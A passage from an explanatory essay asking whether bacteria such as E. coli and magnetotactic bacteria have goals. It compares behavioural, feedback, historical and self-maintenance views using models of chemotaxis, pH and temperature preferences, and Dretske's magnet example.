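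Cells can drift one way at first and later settle the other way. Clark and Grant compare them with gas in a closed tube that contains steel wool, packed densely at one end and loosely at the other. Molecules released in the middle travel further between collisions towards the loose end, so they drift that way at first, but they eventually fill the free space evenly.

For small responses, Clark and Grant derived a score for each aim:

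climbing = (1/α) ∫ w(t) e^(−t/τ) dt

gathering = −(1/α) ∫ w(t) (t/τ + t²/2τ²) e^(−t/τ) dt

Here τ is the average length of a run, α sets the overall strength of the response, and both integrals cover all past moments. Any positive weight raises the climbing score and lowers the gathering score, by amounts that depend on how long ago the moment was (t). A unit of positive weight a tenth of a run ago raises the climbing score by 0.90 and lowers the gathering score by only 0.10. A unit of negative weight two and a half runs ago raises the gathering score by 0.46 and lowers the climbing score by 0.08. A cell can therefore both climb and gather if it gives positive weight to the last moment and negative weight to the more distant past.

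| Response | Climbing | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Best for climbing: all weights positive, strongest for the present | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Best for gathering: all weights negative, strongest about 1.4 runs ago | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Compromise: briefly positive, then negative for longer | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The compromise has the same shape as the measured response to a pulse of attractant, which favours running for about a second and then tumbling for about three. Clark and Grant fitted the compromise to the measurements by adjusting the average run duration, the overall size and the relative importance of gathering. The best fit had an average run of 0.9 seconds, close to the real value, and a relative importance of 0.56 for gathering. Exact adaptation to a constant concentration would require 0.5.

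The compromise is uneven, since the cell keeps about three quarters of the best possible climbing score but only 6 per cent of the best gathering score. Clark and Grant predict that in a gradient that cells climb at one micrometre per second, a settled population would thin out over about 5 millimetres. Idealized cells that could always detect their swimming direction would climb at the same speed but thin out over 0.4 millimetres.

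The fit does not identify the cell's goal, because other assumed goals lead to a similar curve. Clark and Grant treat climbing and gathering as means to one end, meeting as much attractant as possible before dividing. Climbing serves this end in surroundings larger than a few millimetres, and gathering serves it in smaller ones. Colin and colleagues report a later calculation in which much the same response gives a cell the best result in the worst gradient it might encounter. The model that assumed the cell was estimating a concentration also matched measurements reasonably well.

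Mutants offer a better test. The response is positive throughout in cells without working CheZ, where it lasts about five seconds, and in cells lacking both CheR and CheB, where it lasts about one second. Clark and Grant predict that both kinds will first drift up a gradient and later collect at the poor end. If so, someone who filmed the first minutes would say the mutants seek attractant, while someone who looked much later would say they avoid it. Anyone who holds the behavioural view would have to specify a time span before assigning the mutants a goal.

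### A preferred pH and a preferred temperature

*E. coli* climbs aspartate gradients without a preferred concentration at which to stop, but it does have a preferred acidity, which it moves towards from both higher and lower values.

The receptor Tar draws the cell towards acid, and the receptor Tsr draws it away. In *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors*, cells without Tar swam away from a source of acid, cells without Tsr swam towards it, and cells with neither receptor did not respond. Tsr's effect was much stronger near pH 5 than between pH 6 and 7, so it can overcome Tar's where the water is most acidic.

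A simple example shows how this produces a set-point. Suppose Tsr pushes the cell towards higher pH with strength s(9 − pH), and Tar pushes it towards lower pH with strength r(pH − 5). The pushes balance at

pH = (9s + 5r)/(s + r)

If s and r are equal, the balance is at pH 7. At pH 6 the upward push is three times the downward one, and at pH 8 the downward push is three times the upward one. Doubling the amount of Tar doubles r and moves the balance to pH 6.3. These numbers are invented, but in the fuller model in *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients*, the preferred pH also depends on the shares of Tar and Tsr in the receptor clusters.

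The best direct observation of bacteria gathering at an intermediate pH comes from *Serratia marcescens* rather than *E. coli*. *pH-Taxis of Biohybrid Microsystems* describes *S. marcescens* forming a band near the middle of a channel in which the pH ran from 6.0 to 7.6. Until then, the evidence for this behaviour in *E. coli* had come from measurements of receptor signals and from models, and nobody had filmed bacteria gathering from both sides.

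Temperature works differently because the same receptor can draw a cell towards warmth or drive it away. According to *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli*, the receptors Tar and Tsr both draw cells towards warmth in a plain buffer. Warmer cells have more methyl groups on their receptors, which weakens the attraction. Warmth alone cannot reverse it, because a weaker response causes less further methylation. Adapting to an attractant adds more methyl groups, and Tar can then drive the cell away from heat. The cell's preferred temperature therefore depends on the chemicals around it.

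These preferences are implicit set-points for conditions outside the cell. They resemble a thermostat's set-point more closely than steady receptor activity does, although the cell moves rather than changing the water's pH or temperature. On the strict feedback view, the cell still has no goal here. If a mutant makes too much Tar and gathers at pH 6.3, it has reached a new goal on the behavioural view, but on the historical view it has missed its goal, which is the pH at which its ancestors thrived.

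### Following a magnet into the wrong water

Magnetotactic bacteria contain magnetic particles that line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so cells that follow it northwards also swim down, towards mud with little oxygen. Higher oxygen levels harm many of these bacteria. A bar magnet held near the water can reverse their course and lead them up to the surface.

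Fred Dretske made this case famous in 1986 by asking whether the misled bacterium has made a mistake. It has succeeded if its goal is magnetic north, since it is swimming where the local field points, but it has failed if its goal is water with little oxygen. Ruth Millikan argued that the goal is the water, because swimming along the field helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it took them there. Her critics reply that the magnetic particles respond only to the field, so attributing a more distant goal to them adds something the mechanism does not contain.

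Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, holds that a simple organism can be directed at something without representing it, but only if the thing exists. If all the water in a dish is rich in oxygen, a bacterium that represents nothing could be directed at the magnetic field but not at oxygen-poor water in the dish, since there is none. We would have to credit the bacterium with a representation to say that it is mistakenly looking for such water.

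Real magnetotactic bacteria are harder to mislead than the ones in the philosophers' example. Colin and colleagues explain that real ones also respond to oxygen, and that the two responses together place them in a layer of sediment with the small amount of oxygen that suits them. They swim along the magnetic field, and oxygen affects where along it they stay. A bacterium that settles in this layer instead of continuing along the field is not simply heading for magnetic north. An experimenter could confirm this by moving the layer while leaving the field unchanged. But if a mutation removed the response to oxygen, the original dispute would return, and watching the mutant swim would not resolve it.

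### Weighing several goals

Choosing between candidate goals may be a mistake if a bacterium has several at once. Desmond argues that agency consists in weighing goals against one another rather than in pursuing one. A robot lawnmower pursues a goal, but its designer decided in advance what it would do. Natural selection can also fix an organism's behaviour in advance, by favouring set responses to recurring situations.

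Desmond's main example is a gazelle that sees a lion approaching while it feeds. It has inherited a tendency to eat and a tendency to flee, and at some distance the two are equally strong. He compares this with a piece of iron that cools until it becomes magnetized in one direction, although the laws of physics favour none. If selection has not determined what a gazelle should do in exactly these circumstances, the choice is left to the gazelle, and Desmond counts this as the animal causing its own behaviour.

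*E. coli* receives conflicting signals. Tsr mediates attraction to serine and repulsion from leucine, while Tar mediates attraction to aspartate and repulsion from some metal ions. Desmond notes that bacteria sometimes pause when signals compete, and takes this as a sign that their goals are in balance. He leaves open whether they deliberate, which depends on whether selection has already fixed how a cell resolves the conflict. He thinks detailed recordings of single cells might reveal this.

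The evidence so far suggests that *E. coli* follows a fixed rule when signals conflict. When one source released both an attractant and a repellent, the population's response depended mostly on which repellent was used. The preferred pH also results from two opposed tendencies, but the proportions of Tar and Tsr are enough to explain it. Individual cells might differ because each has its own mixture of receptors, and Desmond would regard an idiosyncratic mixture as some reason to attribute the outcome to the cell. Yet chance also gives each cell its own amount of CheR, and therefore its own resting activity, and this does not look like a decision. Desmond's proposal does improve the description of *E. coli*, since "avoid harm, find food and stay near a suitable pH" covers more of its behaviour than any one of these goals.

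### Verdicts on five systems

The table applies each view to five systems. The robot moves in straight lines and turns at random, but it turns less often while its chemical sensor's reading is rising.

| System | Behavioural | Feedback | Historical | Self-maintenance | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | The bottom, to a tiny degree, or none | None | None | None | None worth attributing |
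| Electronic thermostat | A temperature near the set-point | The stored value, at the sensor | The room temperature its users want | None | The chosen temperature, though a mechanical rule predicts as well |
| *E. coli* following a useless attractant | The highest concentration | Steady receptor activity, or none | Food, which it fails to reach | Survival, which this climb does not serve | More of whatever triggers its attractant response |
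| Egbert's protocell | Places that sustain its metabolism | None | What its designers intended | Survival | Keeping its metabolism going |
| Run-and-tumble robot | The source of the chemical | Depends on its program | What its designers built it to find | None | The source of the chemical |

The first verdict on the ball is divided because Nagel wanted to exclude it, whereas McShea and Babcock accept it as the lowest case on a scale of goal-directedness. The bacterium has a goal only on the broad feedback view. That goal lies inside the cell, so the useless attractant is just a disturbance for the cell to cancel.

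The protocell has no set-point, even though it moves when it is short of food and stays where it is when it has plenty. Its catalyst settles at whatever level the local food supports, and nothing returns it to a particular value. The conclusion under self-maintenance applies to a real chemical protocell built on this plan. It does not apply to the simulated protocell, which is a set of numbers in a computer that keeps running even when those numbers reach zero.

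On the feedback view, two robots that move identically can differ in whether they have a goal. A robot whose program only compares each reading with the previous one has no reference value, and so no goal. If an engineer copies the bacterium's methylation loop and stores the number 1/3 as its target, then on the strict view the robot has a goal that the bacterium lacks. That goal is to keep an internal number at 1/3, which is unlikely to be the robot's purpose. On the historical view, the robot's goal depends on what the engineer built it to do. A robot built to find gas leaks fails if it tracks down a bottle of perfume, just as *E. coli* fails when it swims towards methylaspartate.

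### What an experiment could decide

Experiments such as Powers's test can establish which variable a system keeps stable against disturbances. Researchers could change the proportions of Tar and Tsr and see whether cells gather at a different pH, or move the layer of oxygen that a magnetotactic bacterium prefers.

It is harder, though possible, to establish what selection favours. Colin and colleagues describe experiments in which *E. coli* that could follow gradients grew alongside *E. coli* that could not. Chemotaxis gave a larger advantage when the carbon source was poor, and cells also made more of their swimming machinery then. Building and running that machinery can take several per cent of a cell's protein and energy, so these results support the view that chemotaxis persists because it helps nourish the cell. They are only indirect evidence about selection on the cell's ancestors,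 since the experiments measured selection in a present-day laboratory. Chemotaxis also helps bacteria spread into new territory before the food runs out, so selection may have favoured it for more than one effect.

Researchers can also compare how well assumed goals predict new behaviour. Several goals fit the response to a pulse of attractant, but they may lead to different predictions about how mutants will spread out or how cells will behave in a gradient of an unfamiliar shape.

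Some disagreements would remain after all of these experiments. Two biologists could agree that *E. coli* restores its receptor activity, that its ancestors climbed gradients because they led to food, and that this cell will keep swimming towards methylaspartate, yet disagree about whether the cell is achieving its goal or making a mistake. They would be disagreeing about whether a goal is what a system reliably reaches or what its behaviour evolved to obtain, and another measurement of the cell would not settle that.
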